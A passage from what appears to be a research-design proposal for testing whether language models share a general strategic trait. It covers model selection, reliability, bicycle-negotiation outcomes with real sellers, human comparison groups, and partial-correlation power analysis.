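The researchers would choose 60 models, two from each of 30 families, all released within about a year so that general progress doesn't make every ability seem related. The models would range from small to large, because a narrow range lowers correlations, as Campbell and Fiske warn. Every model would use the same simple scaffold, with enough tokens to finish its answers. Fifteen would repeat the tests in a more elaborate scaffold, to check whether the ranking depends on the scaffold.

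The tests would cover the two traits from the example, in games between models and in exercises with people. The researchers would add a third trait that requires no strategy, such as keeping accurate records of orders, and measure it with both models and people. They would run every test in two separate halves to estimate its reliability, and score by formula wherever possible. If a test needed judges, they could copy a rule from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), in which no model judges another from the same provider and human ratings are the main standard.

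The outside criterion could be the price of second-hand bicycles. Each model would negotiate with real sellers, who know that they are dealing with an AI, over bicycles assigned at random. A mechanic would value each bicycle beforehand. The saving would be the valuation minus the price, or zero if the talks failed. If luck moves the saving by about €40 per purchase and the models' true averages differ by about €8 (both standard deviations), the reliability after k purchases is

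8² / (8² + 40²/k),

which is 0.67 for 50 purchases and 0.80 for 100. At 100 per model, the study would need 6,000 negotiations.

Untrained volunteers, business students and professional buyers would take the same tests as the models and buy bicycles from the same pool. Their results would show how the models compare with people. They would also help check the tests, because a negotiation test on which professionals do no better than volunteers may be measuring something other than negotiating skill.

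To control for general capability, the researchers would use a broad set of exams instead of a single leaderboard, because benchmarks can rank the same models differently. In *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), five models' ranking on a test of long conversations agreed moderately with their ranking on LMArena (0.60, where 1 means the same order) and not at all with their ranking on a test of web research (0.00). The paper treats these figures as descriptive because they cover only five models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two underlying dimensions captured most of the variation in an 84-by-133 table of models' benchmark scores, so the researchers should control for both where they can.

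Suppose the simplest analysis, with exam scores as the only measure of capability, finds correlations of 0.60 between the strategic score and savings, 0.55 between exam scores and savings, and 0.70 between the strategic score and exam scores. The partial correlation between the strategic score and savings, controlling for exam scores, is then 0.36. With 60 unrelated models, its interval would be 0.12 to 0.56, which supports a strategic trait. If the two models in each family were practically identical, the interval would be −0.01 to 0.64, and the study would be inconclusive.

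Several results would be evidence against a strategic trait. The strategic tests might correlate with the exams as strongly as with one another, even after correction for unreliability. The record-keeping test might predict savings as well as the strategic tests do. Or negotiation in games might correlate more with forecasting in games than with negotiation with people, which would suggest a method effect.

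Showing that the strategic score adds nothing to the exams would be harder. Suppose the researchers decide beforehand that a partial correlation below 0.2 is too small to matter. With 60 models, they could rule out a larger correlation only if their estimate was −0.06 or lower. If the estimate was exactly zero, they would need nearly 100 models. They would probably have to repeat the study with new models and pool the results.

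The two negotiation scores might also be uncorrelated. Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations for this. Perhaps neither test measures negotiation, perhaps only one does, or perhaps bargaining with models and bargaining with people are different skills. The bicycle purchases would help decide between these explanations. If the exercise with people predicted savings and the game did not, for example, a firm choosing an agent to deal with human sellers could ignore the game. The game might still be useful for choosing an agent to bargain with other firms' agents.
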